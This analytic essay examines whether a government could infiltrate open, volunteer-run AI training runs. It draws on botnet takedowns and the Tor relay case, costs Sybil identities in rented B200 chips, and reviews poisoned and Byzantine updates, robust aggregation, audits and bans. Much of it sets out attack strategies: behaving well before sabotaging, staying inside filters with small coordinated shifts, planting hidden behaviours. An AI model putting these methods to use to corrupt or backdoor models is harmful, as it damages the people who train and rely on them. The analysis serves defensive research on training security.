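Six weeks later, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31%. But on 10 July a new version without the peer-to-peer layer appeared in spam emails, according to Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability*. Peters (2014), in *New GameoverZeuS Variant Found In The Wild*, wrote that it was unclear whether the same people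 were behind it. Softpedia's *Gameover Zeus Botnet May See a Second Take Down* reported that the new version had infected almost 10,000 devices by the end of the month.

That was small compared with the old network, which stayed under official control. Keeping control took continuing work because infected machines kept generating new web addresses every week, and in August 2015 the Pittsburgh court was still extending its orders, in a *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2015). Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist*, an excerpt from a book by Josephine Wolff, calls the setback significant "if temporary", since Bogachev stayed free and other criminals copied his methods. That is fair as a judgement on the crime, but the operation worked very well at disabling this particular network.

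### Kelihos

Researchers sinkholed Kelihos, a spam botnet, in September 2011 and again in March 2012, but a new version appeared each time. In *Application for a Search Warrant*, from April 2017, FBI agent Peterson asked a court in Alaska for permission to send the bots false peer lists and other messages that would cut them off from their operator. He estimated that 25,000 to 100,000 computers were infected, only 5% to 10% of them in the United States, so the false lists must have circulated mostly among machines abroad.

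The court approved the warrant on 5 April under Rule 41, the federal rule on searches, which had recently changed to make such warrants easier to obtain. The same day, in *United States v. Levashov* (2017), it ordered the American registries to hand over three web addresses that Kelihos bots used as a backup. A Justice Department official stressed to reporters that there had been "no entry into the computers to take information", according to CyberScoop's *DOJ moves to topple Kelihos, one of the world’s largest botnets*. In August Peterson asked the same judge for another warrant.

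This time the authorities also caught the operator, Peter Levashov, whom Spanish police arrested around 7 April 2017. American prosecutors had charged him in 2009 over an earlier botnet, but dropped the case in 2014 because they could not get hold of him. Kelihos does not seem to have come back since his arrest. This is only one case, but it suggests the arrest did more than the poisoning to keep the botnet from returning.

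### Trickbot

Trickbot began as another program for stealing bank details. By 2020 it had infected at least a million computers and become a common way to deliver ransomware. It relied mainly on central servers, so attackers could disrupt it without joining as peers. On 22 September 2020, and again on 1 October, someone sent the bots a settings file that listed each machine's own address as that of the control server. Bots that accepted the file then tried to connect to themselves instead of the criminals' server. Someone also poisoned the criminals' database by adding millions of invented victims.

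The Washington Post reported on 9 October that US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, was responsible. Four American officials told the paper that the operation was meant to protect the coming election and that they did not expect it to shut the botnet down for good. Microsoft was meanwhile preparing its own operation, apparently without coordinating with the military. A federal court in Virginia granted the company an order, partly because of a new argument that Trickbot infringed its copyright. By 20 October, Microsoft reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified. The 128 included 59 that the criminals had tried to bring online after the operation began.

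Trickbot recovered quickly. Cyber Command, if it was responsible, sent a second false file nine days after the first, which suggests that the criminals had already repaired much of the damage. Security companies again ranked Trickbot among the most common malicious programs in 2021, and its operators did not retire it until early 2022. Even a short disruption may have been enough for a government that wanted a quiet few weeks around an election.

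### The Tor relays

Tor hides who is visiting which website by passing traffic through a chain of volunteer-run relays, so that no single relay should reveal both the visitor and the website. Anyone can set up a relay, and most users have done nothing wrong, so Tor resembles an open training run more closely than any botnet does.

In July 2014 the Tor Project, the non-profit that develops the software, announced that one party had been running about 115 relays on the network since the end of January. These relays made up about 6.4% of the capacity of Tor's "guards", the relays through which users enter the network. They added a hidden signal to traffic at one end of a connection and checked for it at the other, which could reveal who was looking up or running a hidden website.

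A Tor user at that time normally had three guards and replaced them every month or two. With the intruder's 6.4% share, the chance that at least one of the three belonged to it was about 18% (1 − 0.936³). After three complete sets of guards, the chance was about 45%. These figures are rough because they treat each choice as independent, but they show that an intruder with a small share can reach many users if it stays for months.

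The relays' internet addresses all fell in two blocks, and the Tor Project's monitoring software flagged the relays when they joined. The project's staff decided they were too small a part of the network to worry about and left them alone for five months.

Suspicion fell on researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, who had advertised and then cancelled a conference talk on unmasking Tor users cheaply. The FBI later used information from the institute to identify Brian Farrell, who had helped run Silk Road 2.0, a drug market on Tor. In November 2015 the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying the university at least $1 million for the attack. The FBI called that claim inaccurate, and the university implied that it had complied with a subpoena and had not been paid.

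In February 2016, a federal judge in Seattle confirmed that the institute had found Farrell's address during research funded by the Defense Department, and that the FBI had then obtained it by subpoena. No public evidence shows that a judge approved the infiltration in advance, as judges did for GameOver Zeus and Kelihos. The researchers had exposed ordinary users to the same attack as drug dealers, which was the Tor Project's strongest complaint.

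### Operations since 2024

Recent American operations have gone further by removing or disabling malware on people's devices. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware from hundreds of home and office routers that Chinese state hackers were using. In September 2024 it described taking over the control system of another Chinese-run network, which had more than 200,000 devices, and sending commands that disabled the malware on them. The network's operators tried and failed to stop the FBI by flooding its servers with traffic. In January 2025 the department reported that a similar operation with French police had removed a spying program from about 4,250 American computers. All three operations had court approval and worked by sending commands to the infected devices, so they didn't need false peers.

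In September 2024 the broadcaster NDR reported that German police had watched Tor relays for long periods and used the timing of traffic to identify an administrator of a child-abuse site. This is the closest recent parallel to the earlier Tor case, and here too the relays kept working normally while the police watched.

### Why a training run is a different target

In the botnet cases the court had a criminal to act against and victims to protect. The Justice Department could say it was acting for hundreds of thousands of people whom the criminals had "unwittingly infected", and few of them would probably have objected. A volunteer in a training run installed the software on purpose, and poisoning the run would waste their electricity and spoil work they chose to do. The laws behind the orders against Bogachev and Levashov concern fraud and interception, and a lawful training run involves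 neither.

Volunteers can also respond in ways a botnet's victims cannot. The owner of an infected computer did not know there was a network to rejoin, so a machine stayed isolated once the FBI had cut it off. Members of a training run follow its progress, and if their machines lose contact they can get new software from the project's website or chat channel. A government would have to take over those channels as well. In Operation Tovar, the FBI could take over the botnet's backup channel because most of the backup addresses fell under American registries.

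The method would not transfer directly to today's runs either. Covenant-72B and the Pluralis runs depended on central services, so their peers did not need to share addresses with one another in the way that let sinkholes spread through a botnet. A run with no central services would need another way for its peers to find one another. It might then have both of the weaknesses that Rossow and colleagues found in botnets, and so be easier to infiltrate.

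The Tor case shows that a government-funded party can stay inside a lawful, volunteer-run network for months, even after the organisers have noticed it. That party's relays only had to monitor traffic, which they could do while carrying it as well as any honest relay. But a saboteur in a training run has to send bad work, which a validator might catch.

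## Fake identities and what they cost

In a *Sybil attack*, an attacker joins a network under several fake identities to gain extra influence. In a training run, the attacker could use those identities for three purposes.

An infiltrator could use fake identities in three ways. The first is to outvote the honest peers. Most rules for combining updates safely assume that corrupt peers are a minority, and a party that holds enough places can make that assumption false. The second is to crowd honest peers out of a run that has a limited number of places. The third is to return under a new name after being banned. Outvoting and crowding out require many identities at once, but returning requires only one new identity after each ban, so a limit on how many identities a party can run at once doesn't prevent it.

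### Douceur's argument

The standard result on Sybil attacks comes from *The Sybil Attack* (2002), in which Douceur argued that a large network cannot prevent them without a trusted authority. He distinguished an *entity*, a party that really exists, from an *identity*, the name it shows to others. Members of a network see only identities. A member can ask an authority whether two identities belong to different entities. Without an authority, it can only test them itself or take the word of members it has already accepted.

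Two strangers can prove that they are separate parties only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, so the test must use up some resource, such as computing power. Let ρ be the attacker's resources divided by those of the weakest member the network wants to admit. The attacker can then pass as ρ members, rounded down. For example, if the network wants to admit ordinary home computers, an attacker with a thousand times the computing power of one can pass as a thousand members.

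Even this limit holds only if the network tests everyone at once. If it tests newcomers one after another, a single machine can pass, free its resources and pass again under another name, any number of times.

Vouching has similar problems. If a network admits anyone whom *q* existing members vouch for, an attacker who gets *q* identities in can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even a weak attacker gains if honest members run their tests at different times. If there are 100 honest members and five must vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can show a different name to each group of five and end up with 20 identities.

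Douceur proved all this in a model that favours the defender, where every message arrives and nobody can jam the network. The defence works only if all members have nearly equal resources, all of them test all newcomers at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of corrupt parties. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network, and they are no easier to meet in a modern training run.

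A count of registered identities doesn't show how many parties took part in a training run. Lidin and colleagues counted 70 contributors to Covenant-72B by their registrations and call the figure a lower bound, because a registration can change hands. But one party can also hold several registrations, so the true number of participants could be lower than 70.

Unlike many of the systems Douceur had in mind, a training run can make good use of two honest updates from the same owner. Those systems kept copies of a file on several machines for safety, and the copies gave no protection if one owner secretly owned all the machines. The organisers of a training run can therefore tolerate some Sybil identities, as long as each one costs enough, or has to do enough work, to keep their number down.

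### Ways to charge for an identity

The simplest charge is a registration fee, which discourages people from joining in bulk and makes anyone who is banned pay again to return. However, a fee high enough to deter an intelligence agency would drive away almost every volunteer.

A *stake* is a deposit that the network can confiscate for bad behaviour. An honest member gets it back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime, so the network can set a stake higher than a fee. Stakes work only if somebody detects the bad behaviour. In *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie observe that earlier learning systems with deposits had not dealt with the risk that Sybil identities would send poisoned updates.

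Staking can also let a rich infiltrator buy a more powerful position than a peer's. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Bittensor run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Validators had to put up a stake, and the one with the largest stake published the list of peers whose updates counted and told newcomers where to find the current checkpoint. The paper presents this as a simplification that later versions could decentralise. While it lasted, the most powerful position in the run was in effect for sale. A government might have found that position more useful than ten peers, although buying so many tokens would probably have attracted attention.

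#### Proof of work and SyDeLP

Under *proof of work*, a newcomer has to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. In Douceur's version, the network picks a random number, and the newcomer looks for values to attach to it so that the hash of the result ends in a given number of zero bits. The newcomer can only guess, and each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking the answer takes one calculation. Honest peers have to do the same work, which uses computing they could have spent on training.

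Mosqueda González and colleagues tried to reduce that burden in 2025 with a protocol called SyDeLP. Before every update, each peer solves a puzzle whose steps must run one after another. The puzzle includes the peer's own key and a hash of the latest public record, so a peer cannot reuse a solution for a second identity or prepare one early. A filter then accepts the updates that most resemble one another. A peer's next puzzle gets easier each time its update is accepted and harder each time it is rejected.

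After Φ more acceptances than rejections, the difficulty is

D × ((T − α) / (T − 1))^Φ

where D is the starting difficulty, T is the number of rounds in the run and α is a security setting of at least 1. If T is 100 and α is 2, a peer's work falls to about 60% of the starting level after fifty acceptances.

An infiltrator could exploit the discount by behaving well at first and using the effort it saves to create new identities. Under the formula, a party that can solve P puzzles a round at full difficulty can build up at most αP identities by the end. With α at 2, a party that could support 20 identities at the start can reach 40. The organisers are safe if their filter can tolerate 40, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about the attacker's computing power. That assumption is fair for a hobbyist, but a government could buy more machines. Running the steps in sequence prevents anyone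 from rushing one puzzle, but not from solving many in parallel.

In the researchers' test, 100 simulated peers, 33 of them malicious, trained a small program to recognise spam text messages. SyDeLP kept the program's score close to the unattacked result against more kinds of attack than two rival defences did. But all three defences failed when each malicious peer trained separately on data with the labels swapped, and the score fell almost to zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

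This test also didn't really examine the resources needed to obtain identities. The researchers fixed the number of malicious peers at 33 and set the filter to tolerate 40, so the attackers never had to obtain enough identities to exceed the limit. They left the worst case, in which an infiltrator saves up its discounts, for later work.

#### Proof of training

Covenant-72B and the earlier Bittensor run used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which requires peers to earn their place by training. In every round, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of text. An honest update should improve the model more on that text than on other text, and a peer whose updates repeatedly fail this comparison loses its score. The check is meant to catch people who copy someone else's update, or who register twice and send the same update under both identities.

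In the earlier run, the validator could compare only five peers per round. It picked them at random, so someone with several identities could not know in advance which ones would have their work checked. These random checks come fairly close to the simultaneous test that Douceur thought impractical.

Proof of training wastes much less computing than a puzzle because the work goes into the model, but it makes joining harder for people who lack the hardware. A single H100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, could handle a peer's workload in the earlier run, whereas peers training Covenant-72B were expected to have at least eight of the newer B200s.

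#### Identity checks

Organisers could also ask members to prove who they are. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of the papers on the subject either recommended some form of certification or offered no solution. Certification is the only approach that could in principle eliminate Sybil identities, but the certifier must make sure that nobody obtains two certificates, and the survey points out that Douceur gave no method for doing so.

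This defence is even weaker against a government, because governments issue the passports and register the companies that a certifier would check. Identity checks would also deter volunteers who value anonymity and give an open training run a central office that a government could put under legal pressure.

Some networks implicitly rely on an authority. Douceur's examples include systems that identify members by internet address, which a central body allocates, or by a key built into a machine's hardware. A hardware key can prevent someone from passing off one machine as ten, but someone who owns ten machines can still have ten identities.

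### Looking for copies

Before SyDeLP, some researchers hoped to recognise Sybil identities by their similarity. They reasoned that a party running many fake peers on one poisoned dataset would send nearly identical models from all of them. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) presents SybilWall, a defence based on this idea. Each peer compares the models its neighbours have sent over time, along with some they pass on from more distant peers, and gives little weight to any that are too alike.

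They tested SybilWall on image-recognition tasks with 99 honest peers. On a set of handwritten digits, the attacker did worse as it added more Sybil connections, because the extra copies made it easier to spot. But SybilWall had no defence against a single attacker who made no copies. It also only slowed attacks that planted a hidden trigger, which kept becoming more successful as training went on. In the later test on spam messages, Mosqueda González and colleagues found that SybilWall could not effectively counter the poisoning.

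SybilWall also assumes that the attacker lacks the resources to train each identity separately. Werthenbach and Pouwelse mention click farms, which have rooms full of devices, as attackers that could do so, and a government certainly could. Similarity is even less useful as a clue in Gauntlet, which assigns each participant its own portion of text. An infiltrator that trains every identity on its assigned portion, as the rules require, will produce updates that differ from one another much as honest ones do.

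### What seven or ten places would have cost

In an average round of Covenant-72B, 24.4 peers were active and the validator accepted updates from 16.9 of them, with a cap of 20. Many defences against corrupt peers stop working when those peers hold either just over a third or half of the places, which is seven or ten out of 20. At eight B200s per peer, an attacker would need 56 chips to fill seven places and 80 to fill ten.

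Rental prices for the B200 vary widely. Beam's *NVIDIA B200 Pricing* gives a median of $6.70 per chip-hour across 20 providers and a list price of $14.24 at Amazon's cloud service. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $9.52 on 28 November. For 30 days of continuous use, the costs are as follows:

| Places held | Chips | At $6.70 (median, Beam) | At $9.52 (EconoTimes) | At $14.24 (Amazon, Beam) |
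|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 20 | 56 | $270,000 | $384,000 | $574,000 |
| 10 of 20 | 80 | $386,000 | $548,000 | $820,000 |

An agency should easily find 80 chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the weeks before the EconoTimes figure.

These sums assume that the validator accepts every update the infiltrator sends. In practice, it left out about three in ten active peers in an average round. An infiltrator with the same acceptance rate would need ten peers to hold seven places, which raises the lowest estimate from $270,000 to $386,000 a month. A professional team with reliable machines would probably do better. It would also recover some of its money, because the network pays successful peers in tokens.

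The cost grows with the size of the run. At the reported pace, with all 20 places filled, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 69 days. Holding seven places throughout would cost roughly $620,000 at the median price. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 21 times as much computing, so the same share would cost about $13 million, and at 10²⁶ FLOP about $130 million. Many governments could not afford the last figure, but the largest intelligence services could. On price alone, the second premise looks sound for any open run that exists today.

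That premise also requires that nobody notices the places have one owner, and money cannot guarantee that. Seven new peers would have raised the number of active peers from about 24 to 31 and equalled a tenth of the identities known to have contributed during the whole run. The Tor Project noticed when 115 new relays joined its much larger network.

### Paying in useful work

To keep its places, the infiltrator has to help train the model it wants to spoil. A Covenant-72B peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step and took 30 steps a round, or about 11.8 million tokens. At roughly 21 minutes a round, there are about 2,040 rounds in 30 days. Seven peers would therefore process about 170 billion tokens in a month, 15% of the run's total. That would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than the entire INTELLECT-1 training run. Ten peers would process about 240 billion tokens,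 or 22%.

Some of this work would replace what honest peers would have done. On average about three of the 20 places were empty, so seven strong newcomers would fill those three and push out roughly four honest peers. Each round would then cover 18% more text. If the infiltrator kept this up from the start, the run would finish in about 69 days instead of 81. A government that wants to delay a model would then have to cause more than about 12 days of delay to gain anything. A shorter period of good behaviour would speed up the run less, but it would give the infiltrator less time to build up a score.

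Crowding out honest peers makes little sense as a method on its own. The run loses nothing while the infiltrator's peers do good work, and once they stop, the honest peers they displaced can return. Covenant-72B's organisers kept slightly more peers active than they could use, so that a replacement was always ready.

Gauntlet's payments are also meant to discourage an owner from splitting hardware among many identities. The system pays each peer in proportion to the *square* of its lead over the lowest-scoring peer:

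share of reward = (score − lowest score)² / sum of the same quantity over all peers

An owner with ten chips can run them as one peer or as ten. If, for simplicity, a peer's lead is proportional to its number of chips, one peer with all ten has a lead of 10, which counts as 100 when squared. Ten peers with one chip each have a lead of 1 apiece, so together they count as only 10. The owner therefore loses roughly nine tenths of the reward by splitting up. Real scores depend partly on rankings, so the loss would not be exactly nine tenths, but Lidin and colleagues use the same ten-chip case to explain what they intended.

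Squared payments deter people motivated by money, but an agency would care more about influence, which the 2025 run distributed differently. The 15 highest-scoring peers each had a fifteenth of the weight in the combined update and everyone else had none, so an enormous peer had no more influence than the one in fifteenth place. An agency would therefore accept lower pay and divide its chips among as many identities as it could keep in the top 15. Squared payments still raise its costs indirectly, because they encourage honest owners to concentrate their hardware, and each of the agency's identities then has to compete with stronger peers.

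The obligation to do useful work is a burden for a government that wants to deny others a good model, because it has to spend money improving the model before it can do any harm. If the government wants subversion instead, the training serves its aim, since a planted behaviour is more useful in a model that people want to use.

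## How corrupted updates do harm, and how robust averaging limits it

An infiltrator with seven or ten places in a run can damage the model only through the updates it sends. The damage depends on the aggregation method, and a plain average offers no protection.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one *Byzantine* peer, meaning a peer that may send anything through malice or fault, can set the result of a plain average to any value. Suppose ten peers each send a single number. A Byzantine peer that wants the average to equal U sends ten times U minus the sum of the other nine numbers, which cancels out their contribution. The same method works for each of the billions of numbers in a real update. Giving the peers unequal weights doesn't prevent this unless the attacker's weight is zero.

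If nine honest peers each send +1 and one attacker wants the average to be −1.1, the attacker sends 10 × (−1.1) − 9 = −20. The average is then (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest updates. The median, which is the middle value when the numbers are in order, stays at +1 whatever the attacker sends.

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows every other update, but a real infiltrator may not learn them in time. An infiltrator who only wanted to wreck the model could do so without that knowledge by sending any enormous update. But such updates are easy to catch, and Covenant-72B's software shrank them before averaging.

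### Equal sizes turn sabotage into delay

Suppose the software rescales every update to the same length. The most direct sabotage still available is to send the exact opposite of the honest update. If the honest update is g and a share f of the peers sends −g, the average is

(1 − f) × g + f × (−g) = (1 − 2f) × g

As long as f is below one half, the model still moves in the right direction, but by less.

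| Corrupt places out of 20 | Share f | Remaining step | Length of an 80-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0.7 | 114 days |
| 7 | 35% | 0.3 | 267 days |
| 9 | 45% | 0.1 | 800 days |
| 10 | 50% | 0 | Never finishes |

The last column assumes that progress is proportional to step size and that the organisers do nothing. They could take larger steps. With seven corrupt places, multiplying each step by 3.3 would restore its normal length. But honest updates differ from one another at random, and the multiplier would magnify those differences too. A validator that scores updates should also be able to easily reject an update that is the exact opposite of an honest one, so the table describes a run whose only defence is limiting the size of updates.

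Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, found the same factor in a system that equalises peers' influence even more strictly. Each peer reports only whether each parameter should go up or down, and the majority decides. The researchers proved that training still works if the fraction f of peers that invert their votes is below half, but the part of the error bound that comes from random noise grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f). That part shrinks only with the square root of the number of peers, so with 35% of the votes inverted, a run would need about eleven times as many peers to offset the increase.

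Honest peers also vote wrongly sometimes, which lowers the share of attackers a run can tolerate. If a fraction f of peers are attackers who always vote wrongly, and each honest peer is right with probability p, correct votes make up (1 − f) × p of the total. They are a majority only if f is below 1 − 1/(2p), a condition that *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) also derives. The limit is one half if honest peers are always right, a third if they are right 75% of the time, and a sixth if they are right 60% of the time.

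### Rules that limit outliers

*Robust aggregation* combines updates in a way designed to give a usable result even when some of them are corrupt. Researchers have proposed dozens of rules for doing this, and most build on one of four ideas.

The *median* rule takes the middle value for each parameter separately. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. In the ten-peer example, dropping one value from each end leaves eight copies of +1. The organisers must drop at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, so they have to guess how many there are.

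*Krum*, a method from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one peer's whole update. It adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. If the score included every update, a group of attackers could send distant values to drag the centre of the whole set towards them, and an accomplice could get its own update selected by placing it at the new centre.

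*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced *centred clipping*. The software measures each update's difference from a reference point, normally the previous round's result. It shortens any difference larger than a set radius to that radius, averages the differences, and adds the average to the reference point. With a reference of +1 and a radius of 1, the attacker's −20 counts as 0 and the result is 0.9. Clipping around zero would give 0.8, which is the 1 − 2f result for one attacker in ten.

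| Rule | Corrupt peers tolerated out of 20 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | None |
| Median | 9 | Loses correct signals that only a few peers send |
| Trimmed mean | 9 | Needs a guess at the number of attackers |
| Krum | 8 | Compares every pair of updates and uses only one |
| Centred clipping | 2 proven, more in tests | Needs a good reference point and radius |

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee that Krum tolerates eight attackers among twenty peers applies only if an honest update's typical error is less than about 1/28 of the true gradient's length. Even with two attackers, the error must be below about a seventh of that length. Bernstein and colleagues measured the noise while training a small image model and found that, after about 40 passes through the data, every number in the gradient was at most about 1.15 times as large as its typical random error, so Krum's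 guarantee would not have covered that run. Larger batches reduce the error, and Krum may still work when its guarantee doesn't apply.

Using only one update also discards the work of the other nineteen peers. MultiKrum, a popular variant, instead averages several of the best-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, years after people had begun using it.

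Rules that favour the middle of the updates can fail even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits in which each digit was half as common as the one before. The median and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, because the two most common digits made up 75% of the images and the model learned only those. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem. The test was extreme, since each of the 16 peers processed one image at a time, whereas a Covenant-72B peer processed millions of words in a round. But language also has many rare words and subjects, and the researchers warned against using the median or Krum on language tasks.

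The compression in today's runs also makes it difficult to replace the average with a median. Covenant-72B's peers left most of the numbers out of each update, and the omitted numbers counted as zero. The median of twenty updates at any position would therefore be zero unless about half of the peers had sent a number for that position.

### Why a corrupt majority wins

Suppose ten peers send +1, ten send −1, and one of the two groups is corrupt. The list of numbers is the same whichever group it is. A rule that uses only this list must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. If eleven of the twenty peers are corrupt, a rule that follows the larger group will follow the attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues state more generally that once more than half of the peers are corrupt, the error of any aggregation rule can be unlimited.

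Better statistics cannot get around this argument, but organisers can do so with outside information. They might know who some of the peers are, test updates on text they trust, or repeat a peer's calculation to check that the peer did it honestly. Open runs rely heavily on such checks, and without them an agency holding ten of Covenant-72B's twenty places would have controlled the average.

### Small shifts among honest differences

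An attacker who controls fewer peers can try to keep the corrupted updates within the normal variation among honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that this works against rules meant to tolerate far more attackers. Honest updates vary around the right answer, and some are far from it by chance. If all the corrupt peers shift their updates slightly in the same direction, each corrupted update can look more typical than some honest ones, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove honest work. The small shifts do not average out, because the corrupt peers all make them in the same direction every round.

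Their main test used a small image-recognition model and 51 peers, a fifth of them corrupt. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. Bulyan combines Krum with trimming and is supposed to work with up to a quarter of peers corrupt. Krum can adopt a corrupt update whole, while an average dilutes it among the honest ones. A plain average with limits on update size, roughly what Covenant-72B used, is therefore a more sensible choice than the theory of outliers alone would suggest.

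The attackers in that test shared information with each other. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) report that attackers who never communicate can still get past eight defences on six datasets. They argue that coordination is impractical, because an attacker who needed 20% of a million phones would have to direct 200,000 of them. But an agency could easily coordinate seven peers in its own building, so the older, coordinated attack is at least as relevant to an open training run.

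#### When honest peers have different data

The more honest peers disagree, the more room an attacker has to hide. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how far this lowers the tolerable share of attackers. They use a number B for how quickly honest peers' disagreement grows as their average gradient gets larger. No method can guarantee a good result unless the corrupt share is below

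1 / (2 + B²)

The limit is the usual one half when B² is 0, a third when B² is 1, and a quarter when B² is 2.

The proof extends the argument about +1 and −1 to a corrupt minority. In its example, one small group of peers has data favouring one model, an equally small group has data favouring another, and everyone else's data barely distinguishes between the two. Either small group could be the attackers, because the other peers' data is consistent with both possibilities. Any model that is good if the first group is the attackers is bad if the second group is.

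Damage also grows quickly as the number of attackers nears the limit. With twenty peers and B equal to 1, going from two attackers to six makes the smallest error that can be guaranteed 21 times larger. The proof covers simple mathematical problems with a single best answer, so the exact multiple may not hold for a language model.

Some researchers reduce the differences between updates before they apply a robust rule. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proposes averaging the updates in small random groups first. But one corrupt update can spoil its group's average. If four of twenty updates are corrupt and each group has two members, up to four of the ten averages will be corrupt, which raises the corrupt share from 20% to as much as 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) makes this objection and adds that some random groupings don't reduce the differences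 at all, which gives attackers their best opportunities. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) reports that robust rules in general still perform worse when honest gradients vary a lot.

Open runs that build a model from scratch are in a fairly good position here, because the organisers usually choose the text and hand it out. Two peers' data should therefore differ much less than two hospitals' patient records. Runs are in a worse position when members contribute private data or their own judgements about which answers are better. *Vision Paper* (2026) gives the example of a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker spreading medical misinformation. Their updates could be identical, and no existing method can tell them apart. The paper suggests keeping a few trusted participants as a reference, which would make attacks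 harder but would not solve the problem.

### Remembering earlier rounds

Most of these rules use only the current round's updates. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any such rule can leave a permanent error, even on simple problems and after many rounds of training. Attackers can hide a small shift in each round's noise and repeat it indefinitely.

Their remedy is for each peer to send a running average of its gradients, known as *momentum*, instead of only the latest one:

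new average = (1 − β) × latest gradient + β × old average

The setting β controls how much weight past updates keep. Honest errors point in different directions from round to round, so they partly cancel. With β at 0.9, independent random errors shrink to about 23% of their original size, while a constant malicious shift keeps its full size. A shift that was well within the spread of honest updates may then stand out.

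In tests on an image model trained by 25 peers, momentum generally improved all the robust rules. Five of the peers were attackers in most tests, and eleven were in one. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test, and against the small, coordinated shifts it came close to matching training without attackers. The theory is much weaker than the experiments, because it covers only up to 10% corrupt peers and its error limit contains a factor of 4,000, which the researchers had not tried to reduce. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later showed that redesigned attacks can get around centred clipping by exploiting the reference point that the system broadcasts to every peer.

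Memory also works only if each name stays attached to the same party. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different peers can be corrupt each round, the permanent error returns for every method, including theirs. They suggest registering all participants in advance, which a permissionless run by definition does not do. An infiltrator who can keep rejoining under new names therefore weakens a defence that relies on each peer's history.

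### Random audits and bans

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combined centred clipping with spot checks, in a protocol that needs no trusted central server. One step works as follows:

1. Each peer trains on examples that a public random seed selects, so any other peer can repeat its calculation.
2. The peer cuts its gradient into as many parts as there are peers. It publishes a hash of every part and sends one part to each peer.
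3. Each peer combines the parts it receives by centred clipping and returns the result to everyone.
4. The peers jointly draw a random number that no attacker can predict or control. The draw appoints one or more validators and assigns each of them a peer to check.
5. A validator skips its next piece of training and recalculates the other peer's gradient. If the hashes don't match, it makes an accusation. Everyone then repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two was lying.

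The peers also check that the combining in step 3 was done honestly. Each publishes a few numbers calculated from its own part and the combined result, and these numbers add up to zero if the combination is right. Any peer may also remove another, but is then removed too. If seven of sixteen peers are malicious and one of them uses this rule against an honest peer, six of the remaining fourteen are malicious, a slightly smaller share.

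An attacker can cheat for some time before the audits catch it. With one validator per step and seven attackers among sixteen peers, each attacker has about a 1 in 16 chance of being checked at each step, and the validator is honest about 9 times in 16. The attacker therefore has around a 3.5% chance of being caught per step, and is caught after about 28 steps on average. In the experiments, the peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps.

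The first experiments trained an image model with 16 peers, seven of them malicious. The attackers behaved well for 1,000 steps and then sent reversed gradients, random gradients, outdated gradients, gradients from mislabelled pictures, or small coordinated shifts. With strong clipping and one validator, training recovered from everything except one form of the small-shift attack. Recovering from that form required two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power. Most of the other defences failed against most of the attacks. Without any attack, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by only 0.6%.

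They then trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, from scratch. With 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, the honest peers banned every attacker in 100 to 150 steps, and training caught up with its normal course after about 150. This is the best evidence that an open run can survive an attack by almost half of its members. But the researchers ran each of the two attacks at that size only once. They also left the small coordinated shifts, which had been the hardest attack to stop on the image model, out of all their language-model tests because they were hard to carry out efficiently on real machines.

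#### The rule for newcomers

A protocol that bans cheats has to stop them from rejoining immediately. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, a newcomer's gradients do not count towards the model until randomly chosen peers have approved a set number of them. One missing or false result leads to a ban. The number of newcomers on probation is capped at half the number of trusted peers, and any others have to wait.

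This makes it hard to use one machine for two identities. If the machine does half the work for each and each identity must pass ten checks, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all. An attacker does better to do all the work for one identity, so its number of identities stays roughly proportional to its computing power.

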